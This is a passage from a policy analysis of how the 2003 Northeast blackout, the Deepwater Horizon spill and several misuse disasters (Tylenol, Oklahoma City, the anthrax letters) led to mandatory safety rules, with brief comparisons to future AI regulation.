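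A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to watch for this kind of trouble. It had a program that calculated the condition of the regional grid every five minutes. An engineer switched off the program's automatic timer while fixing an error, then went to lunch without switching it back on. A colleague discovered this at 2:40. The program still gave unusable results, because MISO did not know that a line in a neighboring area had been out since 2:02. The engineer did not have a correct picture that included FirstEnergy's first lost line until about 3:30.

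The task force's investigators found through computer modeling that just before 3:05 the system could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the line that failed first. FirstEnergy therefore had most of an hour to act, for example by cutting off some customers around Cleveland to save the rest. But shortly before 4:06 another important line shut down, and over the next six minutes the failure spread through eight states and Ontario.

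About 50 million people lost power, some of them for four days. Parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, and it reduced Ontario's manufacturing shipments by 2.3 billion Canadian dollars.

Four days later, a media outlet published a statement in which a group claiming to belong to al-Qaeda took credit for the blackout. Investigators found no sign of sabotage or a computer attack, and an FBI official told Congress that the claim appeared to be "no more than wishful thinking." If the claim had been true, Congress might well have concentrated on guarding power stations. Instead, the blame fell on the companies and the system meant to supervise them.

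### The rules that companies had broken

NERC's investigators identified seven violations of its voluntary rules, which the task force published.

- FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe condition within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- It did not warn neighboring systems of the emergency.
- It did not use its analysis software to assess the condition of its grid.
- Its monitoring equipment did not alert operators to important changes.
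- MISO did not tell other coordinators about potential problems.
- MISO used out-of-date information to supervise operations as they happened.
- MISO and PJM, the coordinator of a neighboring region, had no joint procedure for dealing with a dangerous overload near their common boundary.

The reliability rules in place before the blackout lacked penalties, but they also had gaps and vague wording. All three of FirstEnergy's main lines failed because of trees, yet NERC had no specific requirement for tree-trimming. The task force had to infer a duty to trim trees from a general instruction to keep equipment within its ratings. Other rules were so vague that companies could reasonably read them in different ways. Investigators could not say exactly which requirement MISO and PJM had violated.

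The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced this vagueness partly to the way NERC made rules. Members voted on the standards they would have to follow, and NERC and its members had known about some of the gaps without closing them quickly. A utility that failed one of NERC's audits did not have to correct the problem. The task force also noted that investigators of earlier blackouts had found strikingly similar causes, and that the industry had not fully carried out their recommendations. It judged that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted" the blackout. This seems about right, since enforcing the existing rules would have dealt with the alarms and the 30-minute limit more surely than with the trees.

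### From the task force to the Energy Policy Act

President George W. Bush and Jean Chrétien, the Canadian prime minister, set up the task force the day after the blackout. It published its preliminary findings in November 2003 and its final report in April 2004, with 46 recommendations. These included enforceable rules on trees near power lines and a way of funding NERC that would not leave it dependent on the companies it oversaw.

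The task force said its most important recommendation was for Congress to make reliability standards mandatory. It did not have to design a system for this, because two energy bills already before Congress, H.R. 6 and S. 2095, contained one. It urged Congress to enact provisions at least as strict as those in the bills.

By then, H.R. 6 had stalled for reasons unrelated to the grid. The House passed the final version in November 2003, three months after the blackout, but supporters in the Senate fell a few votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Many of the bill's opponents objected to a clause protecting the makers of MTBE, a gasoline additive that had polluted groundwater, from certain lawsuits. S. 2095, a smaller bill without that protection, did not pass either.

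Congress could have passed the reliability provisions separately, but a provision that almost everybody supports helps the sponsors of a large, disputed bill, so they have a reason to keep it there. In 2005 the negotiators dropped the protection for MTBE makers, and the Energy Policy Act became law on August 8. According to First and Faugust, the new section on reliability used NERC's consensus text "almost verbatim."

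The broad agreement on the text may explain why the opportunity lasted two years, even though Cairney and Zahariadis would expect most policy windows to close much sooner. Nobody had to renegotiate the reliability provisions each time the larger bill failed. The blackout gave Congress a reason to act on them, but they still couldn't pass without a settlement over gasoline.

### How section 215 works

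The Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity. It moved the grid from voluntary rules to a self-regulatory organization with statutory backing. The U.S. Code sets out the division of labor between the industry body and FERC in some detail:

1. **FERC chooses the body.** It may certify only one organization, which must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid but give them fair representation. Electricity users pay for it through fees. FERC certified NERC in 2006.
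2. **The industry body drafts a standard.** In NERC's process, as FERC describes it, a team of specialists prepares the text in meetings open to the public. Ten groups, including generators, transmission operators and large customers, then vote on it. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority and the approval of NERC's board.
3. **FERC approves the standard or sends it back.** It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard would affect competition. If it rejects any part, it has to return the standard to NERC, because it cannot rewrite the text itself. It can, however, order NERC to submit a standard on a particular problem.
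4. **The industry body enforces it.** NERC delegates most inspections to regional organizations, of which there were originally eight and are now six. NERC or a regional organization can penalize a company after giving it notice and an opportunity for a hearing.
5. **FERC reviews the penalty.** A penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after NERC files it. The company has 30 days to appeal, and FERC can also start a review on its own initiative. It may confirm, change or cancel the penalty, or send the case back.

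FERC can also investigate and punish a company without waiting for NERC. This makes it harder for the industry to protect a member by declining to act.

The maximum fine was originally $1 million per violation per day, and by 2025 inflation adjustments had raised FERC's own limit to about $1.58 million. A fine must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and reflect how promptly the company fixed the problem. Before the law passed, Abel and colleagues had warned that companies might neglect the standards if they could earn more by breaking them than they would lose in penalties. The daily maximum largely addresses that concern for long violations, if NERC is willing to use it.

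Under the law, NERC and FERC cannot order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line, and they do not regulate local distribution networks. FERC has no jurisdiction in Canada, so NERC depends on separate arrangements with the Canadian authorities. Ontario had made NERC's rules mandatory in May 2002, more than a year before the blackout, but this did not protect it from a failure that began in Ohio, where the same rules were still voluntary.

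### Forty-six months

| Date | Step | Months after the blackout, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| August 14, 2003 | Blackout | 0 |
| April 2004 | Final report of the task force | 8 |
| February 8, 2005 | NERC adopts its "Version 0" standards, still voluntary | 18 |
| August 8, 2005 | Energy Policy Act becomes law | 24 |
| February 3, 2006 | FERC issues its rules for the new system | 30 |
| July 20, 2006 | FERC certifies NERC | 35 |
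| March 15, 2007 | FERC approves the first 83 standards | 43 |
| June 18, 2007 | Standards become enforceable | 46 |

According to NERC, the standards took effect on June 4, 2007, two weeks before companies could be penalized for breaking them. The blackout led to a law in just under two years and to enforceable standards in just under four.

At the time of the blackout, NERC had existed for 35 years and the bill text for four and a half, but NERC still lacked usable standards. It had written many of its operating policies and planning guides for engineers who wanted to cooperate, and they were too imprecise to enforce with penalties. In November 2004, NERC finished converting them into 90 measurable requirements, the Version 0 standards. The energy bill was stuck in Congress during this work, so the conversion probably added little to the total delay.

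The remaining 22 months came after the law passed. Congress gave FERC 180 days to write its rules, and FERC finished a day early. It then had to certify NERC. No other candidate had comparable experience, but NERC still had to apply, and FERC had to review its independence and procedures. FERC also had to set up its own reliability office.

Reviewing the standards took longer than any other step. NERC submitted 102 of them in April 2006, and the total had grown to 107 by the time FERC decided. FERC approved 83 and held back 24 until NERC supplied more information. It judged that 56 of the approved standards needed significant improvement and issued more than 330 instructions for changing them. Some companies argued that the law did not allow conditional approval. FERC replied that approving a standard as it stood and ordering NERC to produce a better one were two separate actions. This let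 FERC start enforcing the approved standards in 2007, before NERC had fixed their flaws.

The grid reliability body needed almost two years to turn its new legal authority into enforceable rules, even though it had a much longer history than any AI regulator is likely to have before a crisis.

### Has it worked?

The best evidence that the mandatory standards work comes from the one on managing vegetation near transmission lines. First and Faugust, two lawyers at the agency that approves NERC's standards, report that no tree has caused a cascading blackout in the twenty years since the law. The worst tree-related outage, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and affected only one neighboring system. But cascades are rare, so their absence for twenty years is weaker evidence than it sounds. First and Faugust acknowledge that the record could reflect effective standards or "sheer luck".

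Other causes of the 2003 blackout persisted. During large outages in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011, operators again had an inadequate picture of what was happening on their system. But penalties could be substantial. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million to settle possible violations related to the 2008 outage.

FERC has repeatedly asked NERC for better measures of whether enforcement makes the grid safer. In 2014, FERC reviewed a simplified procedure for minor violations and acknowledged that the procedure saved work, but found it difficult to gauge any direct benefit to reliability. Ten years later, it was still ordering NERC to develop comprehensive performance measures.

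### Paperwork

Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and NERC and the regional organizations at first documented minor ones about as thoroughly as serious ones. A trivial violation with no fine could require a settlement agreement, a second document restating the agreement, the original evidence, a plan for fixing the problem, and proof that the company had fixed it. Cases piled up, and in October 2009 NERC sent FERC 564 penalties in one batch to reduce the backlog. Of these, 541 were for zero dollars, and the other 23 totaled $91,000.

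FERC caused part of this burden by insisting on detailed records and by reviewing settlements as closely as other penalties. It then encouraged NERC to handle small violations more like parking tickets. From 2011 NERC recorded many of them in a spreadsheet, and since 2015 it has been able to close the least serious ones without a penalty. Delays still shrank slowly, with the average age of an open violation falling from 11.9 months in 2012 to 11.2 months in 2013.

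The industry also complained that some requirements did nothing for reliability, and FERC partly agreed. In 2013 it let NERC retire 34 requirements that were redundant or gave little protection, and it later approved retiring 70 more.

FERC has been much less willing to give up public disclosure. It has rejected several NERC proposals to stop publishing minor violations or to reduce FERC's review of them, most recently in 2022. Unlike with INPO's grades, outsiders can therefore check how NERC treats even a small violation by a particular company, except where publication would endanger security.

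### Slow rules

In 2007 NERC expected to develop most standards within 12 months and complicated ones within 15. By 2010 the average was nearly 22 months, and NERC had responded to only about 15 percent of the instructions FERC had issued with the first standards. Industry experts complained that so many revisions were taking them away from their ordinary jobs. They also accused FERC of being too prescriptive and of ignoring the expertise that the law required it to respect.

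A more serious problem underlying the delays was that the companies that would have to obey a new standard could vote it down, even when FERC had ordered NERC to produce one. In 2010, FERC called one such vote a misuse of the process and told NERC to change its rules. NERC and several trade associations objected that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, but FERC maintained that NERC had to answer its orders, though it could choose how. Under the resulting rule, NERC's board can call a new vote with the threshold lowered to 60 percent, or have a standard drafted without waiting for the usual process to succeed.

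NERC then worked through most of its backlog, and by March 2016 it had dealt with 773 of the 819 instructions on standards that FERC had issued since the start of 2007. Its board first used the special procedure in 2024, when members had voted down a standard for solar and wind generators several times and a FERC deadline was approaching. A conference with the industry led to a revised text, which passed an ordinary vote.

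Slow rule-making can leave the grid exposed to a known risk, as it did with cold weather. After a winter storm disrupted power supplies in the Southwest in 2011, NERC began work on a standard requiring preparations for freezing conditions. It abandoned the project after an advisory committee ranked extreme weather as a low priority in 2013 and judged voluntary guidelines to be enough. First and Faugust call this perhaps one of NERC's most regrettable missteps. NERC resumed work on a standard only after another cold-weather emergency in 2018. In 2019, a third of the generating companies surveyed still had no provisions for winter, according to a report that FERC later cited.

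In February 2021, before the new standard was ready, extreme cold led to the largest deliberate power cuts in American history, mainly in Texas, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June, and FERC approved them in August. NERC's next set would have given the owners of existing power plants five years to install protection against freezing. FERC approved that set in 2023 but ordered NERC to shorten the period, pointing out that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2011.

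## 2010: Deepwater Horizon, the safety management rule and the Center for Offshore Safety

Offshore oil companies became subject to a mandatory safety standard six months after their disaster, while Congress took two years to pass the grid law. On April 20, 2010, an explosion and fire struck the Deepwater Horizon rig as it was finishing Macondo, an exploratory well for BP, about 50 miles off Louisiana. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and 17 others were seriously injured. Oil then flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 86 days. The spill was the largest in American history, at more than 4.9 million barrels according to Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023) in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*. BP estimates its total payouts at $67 billion.

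People often confuse two results of the disaster. The federal government made an existing industry practice compulsory. Separately, the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), set up the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center is not a legal regulator and cannot fine a drilling company or stop it from working.

### From BP's accident to the industry's problem

BP was in charge of the well, but Transocean operated the rig and Halliburton did the cementing. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed its own laboratory tests, and the company's managers let the job go ahead, apparently without a successful test. Transocean's crew did not monitor the well adequately. When the blowout began, they failed to divert the mud and gas away from the rig.

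BP had watched its injury statistics closely, and said that injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP's managers had not distinguished preventing slips and sprains from preventing fires and explosions. A company can do well at the first without a reliable system for the second.

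The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that the three companies' mistakes put "in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry." Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported API's objection that a single incident should not cast doubt on everybody else. One accident is weak evidence about a whole industry, but other oil companies were relying on the same contractors, since Transocean was the world's largest operator of offshore rigs and Halliburton had contributed to most of the world's deepwater well completions.

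The government also treated companies alike, temporarily shutting down all deepwater drilling rigs, including those that had nothing to do with Macondo. Careful oil companies suffered for a while because of BP's accident, much as the best-run nuclear utilities had feared they would suffer because of an accident at another utility.

### A standard that had been waiting since 1993

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, had wanted a mandatory safety program for almost twenty years. It began writing a rule in 1991. API asked it to wait while the industry developed its own standard, and MMS agreed and helped draft it. API published the voluntary standard in 1993 as Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75). The first edition did not cover drilling rigs, according to the National Commission's report, quoted in Oil Change International's *API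 is compromised says Deepwater report*.

The voluntary standard, RP 75, seemed to work at first. In 1998, operators responsible for 98 percent of offshore production reported having the kind of program it describes, a safety and environmental management system (SEMS). By 2006 that share had fallen to about 60 percent. These figures come from the final rule, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). It also reports that only 54 percent of operators had a program in 2009, and that some of those programs left out parts of RP 75. The 54 percent is a share of companies, not production, so it does not necessarily mean a further decline.

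In May 2006, MMS asked for views on a mandatory program, and in June 2009 it proposed a rule. The proposed rule covered only four parts of RP 75: analyzing hazards, managing changes, writing operating procedures and keeping equipment sound. Most commenters said SEMS should stay voluntary. API argued that the industry had an admirable safety record, that companies needed flexibility to fit programs to their own cultures, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. MMS data for 2000 to 2009 showed that most accidents and violations involved human factors, not equipment failure.

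The rule was still unfinished when the Macondo well blew out.

### What the 2010 rule required

The agency, by then renamed, published the final rule on October 15, 2010, and it took effect a month later. The rule made all 13 sections of RP 75 mandatory, though only five comments on the 2009 proposal had urged the agency to require every element. The agency said the program would be most effective as a whole, but the disaster probably made it easier to choose the broader version.

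The rule requires the operator of an offshore site to work out what could go wrong there and write procedures for doing the work safely. The operator must review the risks before changing equipment or methods, maintain critical machinery, train workers, prepare for emergencies and investigate incidents. It must also check that its contractors have the necessary skills and follow safe practices. Contractors do 80 percent or more of the work offshore, including the most hazardous drilling.

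The rule prescribes a system for managing risk and leaves most of the choices to the company. The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) considers this approach well suited to offshore drilling, where hazards differ between sites and technology changes quickly. But the rule is harder to enforce than one that specifies a particular valve, because an inspector has to judge whether people are really using the system.

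All the most active operators already had a safety management program, so the agency expected start-up costs to fall on smaller companies. It estimated these costs at up to $365,000 for a moderately active operator without a program and $147,000 for one of the least active. A company that broke the rule could receive a citation or a fine, and it could lose the right to operate if its failures were serious and pervasive.

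### Why six months was enough

The Interior Department already had legal authority over offshore safety, so it did not need a new law. *From Santa Barbara to Macondo to SEMS* (Hunter and McQueen-Borden, 2016) contrasts this with earlier spills, which mainly led to legislation. After a blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, Congress passed two major environmental laws, and in 1978 it amended the main law on offshore drilling. After Deepwater Horizon, most of the response came from regulators.

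API could object to the rule but had no vote on it. Proposals that needed Congress were less successful. The National Commission and others wanted to fund the offshore regulators from the government's oil lease income, and several inquiries called for stronger protection for workers who report dangers. Congress had done neither by the time the National Academies published *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), although it had given the safety regulator enough money to nearly double its inspectors in the Gulf.

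The rule came out too soon to take account of the National Commission's report, which followed three months later and recommended a more demanding approach, like the "safety case" that Britain uses in the North Sea. There, a company has to show how it will control the risk of a major accident at a particular installation, and the regulator must accept its case before work begins. At least a dozen specialists may spend several months on the review. American regulators do not review a SEMS before a company starts using it, so a poor one may go unnoticed until an audit, normally every three years, or until a serious accident.

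The safety case had supporters in the industry too, including a senior Shell executive and the International Association of Drilling Contractors. The Interior Department nevertheless stayed with RP 75. The department had a finished text and a nearly finished rule, while a British-style safety case system would have required inspectors with much broader expertise.

The contrast is somewhat smaller in practice, because American regulators examine drilling plans and equipment before they issue permits. They had also used something close to a safety case for deepwater production since 1995. By 2013 they had approved 1,271 such plans for 410 projects, and those projects had led to one death and no significant spills. Macondo, an exploratory well, was not among them. This record makes it hard to argue that advance review could never work in the United States.

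### Who checks the companies

In October 2011 the Interior Department assigned offshore safety oversight to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) and leasing to a separate bureau. BSEE's first problem with SEMS was judging whether the programs worked. The 2010 rule let operators use their own qualified staff as auditors, and the first audits used different methods and reporting formats.

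BSEE therefore extended the rule in April 2013. Audits now had to be done by independent auditors accredited by a body that BSEE approved. The new rule also added four requirements beyond those in RP 75. Operators had to give workers the authority to stop dangerous work, give them a way to report unsafe conditions, make clear who had the final say on a rig, and involve employees in the program.

A National Academies committee had recommended in 2012 that trained company employees audit sites other than their own, because it thought companies would be more likely to act on findings they "owned". BSEE instead chose outside auditors, presumably because the public would trust them more.

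In 2015 BSEE approved the Center for Offshore Safety to accredit audit firms, and the Center was still the only accreditation body when Delimatsis and colleagues wrote. The operator hires a firm that the Center has accredited, then sends BSEE the audit report and a plan for correcting any deficiencies. BSEE can reject the plan, order another audit or carry one out itself, although by 2023 it had not built up its own group of accredited auditors.

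The second round of audits, which covered 60 programs, was more consistent, and BSEE gave the Center's accreditation much of the credit. A review of the third round, covering 52 programs, found that every operator had a SEMS on paper, but half of all deficiencies were failures to put its policies and procedures into practice. This supports API's warning about paper plans but not its conclusion that the standard should have stayed voluntary, since 46 percent of operators had no program at all in 2009.

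The review also found that auditors were working through a checklist and recommended concentrating on the riskiest operations. BSEE had made similar points after the second round of audits.

Delimatsis and colleagues found that BSEE mostly used its enforcement powers against companies that missed deadlines. In November 2013, 43 months after the blowout, the agency announced citations against 12 operators. It ordered five of them to halt operations because they had not submitted their audit plans and audits. A 2019 enforcement policy also dealt largely with missing documents. BSEE's public list of violations does not give the reason for each one, so outsiders cannot tell how often the agency has punished a company for a program that exists but works badly. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, warned that if BSEE did not check the quality of audits itself,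 the arrangement could "devolve into ineffective industry self-regulation."

### The institute the commission wanted and the one API built

The National Commission wanted the industry to police itself in addition to being regulated by the government. *BP Deepwater Horizon*, Morse's summary for Britain's rail safety body, describes the commission's proposal as a "self-policing entity like INPO" that would cover the whole industry.

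The commission insisted that this body operate separately from API. API wrote the industry's safety standards but was also its main lobbyist, and the commission thought the lobbying compromised API's safety work. Industry officials had told the commission that API's standards did not reflect the industry's best practice. Because the government relied on those standards, their weaknesses also affected federal regulation. The commission considered API "culturally ill-suited" to lead the change it wanted. A new institute could choose the best standards from around the world, including API's where they were good enough.

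API created the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, two months after the commission reported, and made it a unit of its standards and certification division. API was already developing its own deepwater safety program when the report came out. The National Academies argues that this arrangement was practical because the Center did not have to pay for a separate administration and could spend its money on safety. It also points out that the Center belongs to API's technical side, which is organized separately from its lobbying. Delimatsis and colleagues give more weight to API's long-standing preference for keeping the industry free of government oversight.

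API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and it reviews the documents that the Center intends for companies and the public. The Center could have shared API's offices and payroll without this much control, so the administrative savings do not explain why API kept it.

The Center resembles INPO in its purpose more than in how it works:

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety |
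|---|---|---|
| Members | Every utility that operates a reactor | In March 2021, 11 of about 60 operators, 3 of 17 drilling contractors and 4 service companies |
| Pressure to join | The insurer and other utilities | Compulsory only for API members that operate offshore |
| Inspections | By its own teams, with staff from other utilities | By separate audit firms, which it accredits |
| Sharing of results | Chief executives hear every site's grade | Published reports do not identify companies |
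| Response to a bad result | Embarrassment, pressure from other executives, higher premiums | Left to BSEE |

The Center's members are mostly large companies, and by 2023 they represented about 60 percent of production. The Center has reduced its annual fee to a nominal amount, which has attracted some smaller companies. Members also have to give the Center their audit data, which was another obstacle to joining besides cost.

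Above all, the Center lacks INPO's influence over chief executives. The National Academies found that it was not a forum where top executives led or pressured other companies. Drilling companies, contractors and service firms have different interests and belong to competing associations, and fear of lawsuits discourages them from sharing information. The utilities that founded INPO were fewer and much more alike. They also faced a possible ban on new plants, while the shutdown of deepwater drilling was temporary.

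### Sharing information about near misses

The Center collects safety data from its members under confidentiality agreements and publishes annual summaries. BSEE also pays for a separate reporting system, SafeOCS. By July 2022, the companies contributing to its voluntary program accounted for 92 percent of offshore production but were a small share of the companies working offshore.

Individual workers rarely report to SafeOCS. The American aviation system on which it is modeled receives about 100,000 reports a year. Aviation law protects people who report their own mistakes, unless the conduct was criminal, and the aviation regulator has promised not to use airlines' pooled data to punish them. Offshore workers and companies have no equivalent protection. SafeOCS can keep a worker's name confidential, but it cannot promise immunity to someone who helped cause the incident. This seems to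 matter, because in a survey of Transocean crews on four rigs and onshore, 46 percent of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The survey included the Deepwater Horizon, weeks before the explosion.

### What the National Academies could and could not show

The National Academies' 2023 assessment called compulsory SEMS potentially the most significant safety reform after Macondo. It found progress in the audits but uneven commitment. Operators of old wells and platforms in shallow water had twice as many deficiencies as operators in deep water. The assessment also credited the industry with two nonprofits that keep equipment ready to cap a runaway well. To get a drilling permit, a company must show that it can respond to a blowout, and BSEE accepts membership in such an organization as evidence.

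The assessment could not establish that the risk of another major blowout had fallen. The number of recorded accidents was generally low, and too low to show a trend in that risk over the decade. The newer measures, which are supposed to give earlier warning, did not go back far enough to show one. Companies had also removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms for economic reasons unrelated to SEMS, and the removals reduced injuries and small spills.

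The findings on safety culture were worse. The National Academies saw little evidence, apart from the creation of the Center, that companies were working together to improve it. BSEE's inspections still focused on equipment, although most major accidents stem from poor management and organization.

### How API came out of the crisis

Delimatsis and colleagues argue that API emerged from the disaster with more influence. It lost its fight to keep RP 75 voluntary, but the standard became the basis of federal law, and the Center, a unit of API, gained the power to decide who could audit compliance. The 2013 rule also made three of the Center's audit documents compulsory.

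API says it adopted or updated more than 250 safety standards after the spill, and many of these would have been difficult for a government agency to write without the industry's engineers. BSEE can also add requirements, as it did in 2013. API's influence therefore does not prove that the rules are weak, but the regulator still depends heavily on the organization that lobbies it, which the National Commission had wanted to change.

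### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2010 rule adopted the third edition of RP 75, published in 2004. API issued a fourth edition in 2019 with additional ways of managing risk, but the third edition was still the legal standard in 2026.

In July 2025 the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed a proposed third SEMS rule that would adopt the fourth edition of RP 75, update the audit requirements and cover cybersecurity. In June 2026 the bureau's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) updated 40 industry standards and adopted 23 new ones, but the safety documents in that rule concern structures, equipment and work on existing wells, and apparently do not include RP 75. Maritime Magazines' *New RP 75 Training Supports a Safer Offshore Future* describes industry courses that already teach the fourth edition and how to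 audit against it.

A third SEMS rule might not be permanent, because the same agenda includes a proposal that would make every future offshore regulation expire after five years unless the department extended it. The proposal would not give the existing SEMS rules an expiry date, so they could outlast a new one.

The Trump administration has also reopened the well control rule, which covers blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) first issued the rule in 2016 and revised it in 2019 and 2023. In February 2026, BSEE proposed further revisions, following an order to suspend, revise or rescind the 2023 version.

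The largest change came on July 10, 2026, when Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BSEE with the leasing bureau. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Democrats and environmentalists see this as a reversal of a key reform, and that people who investigated the regulators after the spill have warned of trouble for safety oversight. The National Academies found no compelling evidence that MMS had acted inappropriately when it handled both leasing and safety, but also said that the split had given BSEE a clear and focused safety mission. Burgum could reunite the two functions without waiting for Congress, as an earlier interior secretary had done when separating them.

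## 1982 to 2023: disasters caused by deliberate misuse, and disasters that led to no binding rule

Three Mile Island, the 2003 blackout and Deepwater Horizon each made some safety practice more binding, which is largely why people who write about regulation still discuss them. Generalizing from cases chosen this way is risky, because a sample in which every disaster changed the rules cannot show how often disasters leave the rules unchanged, or which conditions made the difference. For example, the grid and offshore drilling both had draft rules before their crises, but so may many industries whose disasters did not change the rules.

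All three crises were also accidents inside the firms that then had to follow the new rules. In a misuse disaster, an outsider uses a product to cause harm, and the company that made it may have done nothing unusual.

### Crises that change little

*Policy Shock*, the main comparative book on the subject, has the same selection problem, which its editors acknowledge. It covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied cases in which some regulatory change typically followed, because they were more interested in how regulation changes after a crisis than in whether it does. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change. The acid rain program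 of 1990 is their example of a major change without a crisis.

Some response nearly always follows a disaster, so it also matters what counts as one. Wiener (2014), one of the book's editors, listed the possibilities in a conference presentation, *Recalibrating Risk*. A government can replace officials, demand more disclosure, raise penalties, reorganize an agency, pay for research, leave the problem to insurers, or tighten standards. Some of these may be cosmetic. A stricter test is whether companies were required to take a precaution they could previously skip.

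### When an outsider causes the harm

A rule made after an accident usually binds the firm that caused the harm. After a deliberate attack, the attacker has already broken the criminal law, so lawmakers who want to do more than punish the attacker have to decide whom else to bind. They could bind the company that makes the product, the shops that sell it, the people who keep dangerous material, or the likely victims. A release standard for AI models would bind the companies that make them.

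American governments have tried to regulate four different groups after misuse disasters. They regulated drug makers after the Tylenol murders, and Congress tried to regulate sellers and buyers after the Oklahoma City bombing. The anthrax letters led to rules for laboratories that kept the bacteria, and the Colonial Pipeline attack led to rules for pipeline companies, the potential victims.

### Tylenol, 1982

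In the autumn of 1982, somebody in the Chicago area put cyanide into capsules of Extra-Strength Tylenol, a common painkiller, and left the bottles on store shelves. Seven people died, the first of them a 12-year-old girl on September 29. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 1982 Tylenol Terror Shattered American Consumer Innocence* reports that nobody knows for sure who did it, and that few over-the-counter medicines then had seals that would reveal tampering.

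Some manufacturers used tamper-resistant packaging, but no federal standard required it. According to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020), the House of Representatives held a hearing on the subject two weeks after the first deaths, and both Congress and the industry were pressing for a way to restore public confidence. The poisonings threatened other companies' sales too, since a shopper who was afraid of Tylenol had little reason to trust the unsealed bottle next to it.

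The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a packaging regulation that November. *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (Hamm, 1983) describes it as covering over-the-counter drugs generally. Freedonia Group's *40th Anniversary of the Tylenol Murders*, written for the packaging trade, dates the announcement to November 5, 37 days after the first death. Makers of capsules and liquids had three months to comply, and all met the deadline. They used glued boxes, shrink-wrapped bands around the neck of the bottle and foil seals under the cap.

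The FDA could act this quickly because it already regulated how companies made and packaged drugs. Tylenol's maker, the most affected company, also had no reason to resist. It had Tylenol back on shelves in new packaging in the fifth week after the deaths, about when the FDA acted, so the rule mainly forced competitors to bear a cost it had already accepted.

The seals did not prevent every poisoning. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule from a bottle with the new packaging, and the manufacturer stopped selling over-the-counter medicines in capsules. But the FDA had made a voluntary precaution compulsory in just over a month. It could act without knowing who the murderer was because it only needed to know how the poison had reached the victims.

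### Oklahoma City, 1995

On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh detonated a truck bomb outside a federal office building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The bomb was mostly ammonium nitrate fertilizer, which his accomplice had bought from a farm supplier under a false name. No federal law required the supplier to check the buyer's identity. After the bombing, the industry and the government relied on dealers to voluntarily report suspicious customers.

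In 1998 a National Research Council committee reported that it knew of no additive that would reliably stop fertilizer from exploding and still leave it practical to use on a farm. With no safeguard like the sealed bottle, the remaining option was to control sales, which is much more trouble because it affects every farmer and dealer who handles fertilizer.

Congress passed a law in December 2007, more than twelve and a half years after the bombing, that told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate ammonium nitrate sales. DHS's *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program* describes the rule that the department proposed in 2011. Every buyer and seller would have had to apply for a registration number, and the government would have checked each applicant against its terrorist watchlist.

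DHS has apparently never issued a final rule. *Ammonium Nitrate Security Statutes and Regulations*, a record kept by the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists a request for comments in 2008, the proposal in 2011, and a June 2019 notice that a national laboratory's technical report was available. In September 2025 the Federal Register's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) still listed the program under "Long-Term Actions", the category for rules that agencies do not expect to finish soon.

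The delay matters because, under the U.S. Code, the law's main prohibitions apply only from six months after the final rule. Without that rule, dealers have no duty to register or to turn away unregistered buyers. The law does protect dealers from lawsuits if they refuse a sale in good faith.

The Oklahoma City bombing, the country's deadliest, led to a law that was binding on paper, but thirty years later there was still no enforceable federal rule on buying the bomb's main ingredient. By 2007 the attack was no longer recent, and nobody seems to have put much pressure on DHS to finish the rule.

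### The anthrax letters, 2001

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two U.S. senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Since 1997, the government had already required laboratories to register before they sent or received certain dangerous pathogens. Congress had ordered this after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail in 1995. But a laboratory that only stored anthrax did not have to tell the government, and it largely decided for itself who had access.

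Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred some groups of people, including convicted felons, from possessing the listed pathogens. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 required every laboratory that held them to register and the people who worked with them to undergo a government background check. The first rules under that act took effect in February 2003, about 17 months after the first letters.

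It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letters. The first were postmarked a week after September 11, when Congress was passing security laws of all kinds with little opposition. Congress could also extend an existing pathogen list and registration system, which probably saved months.

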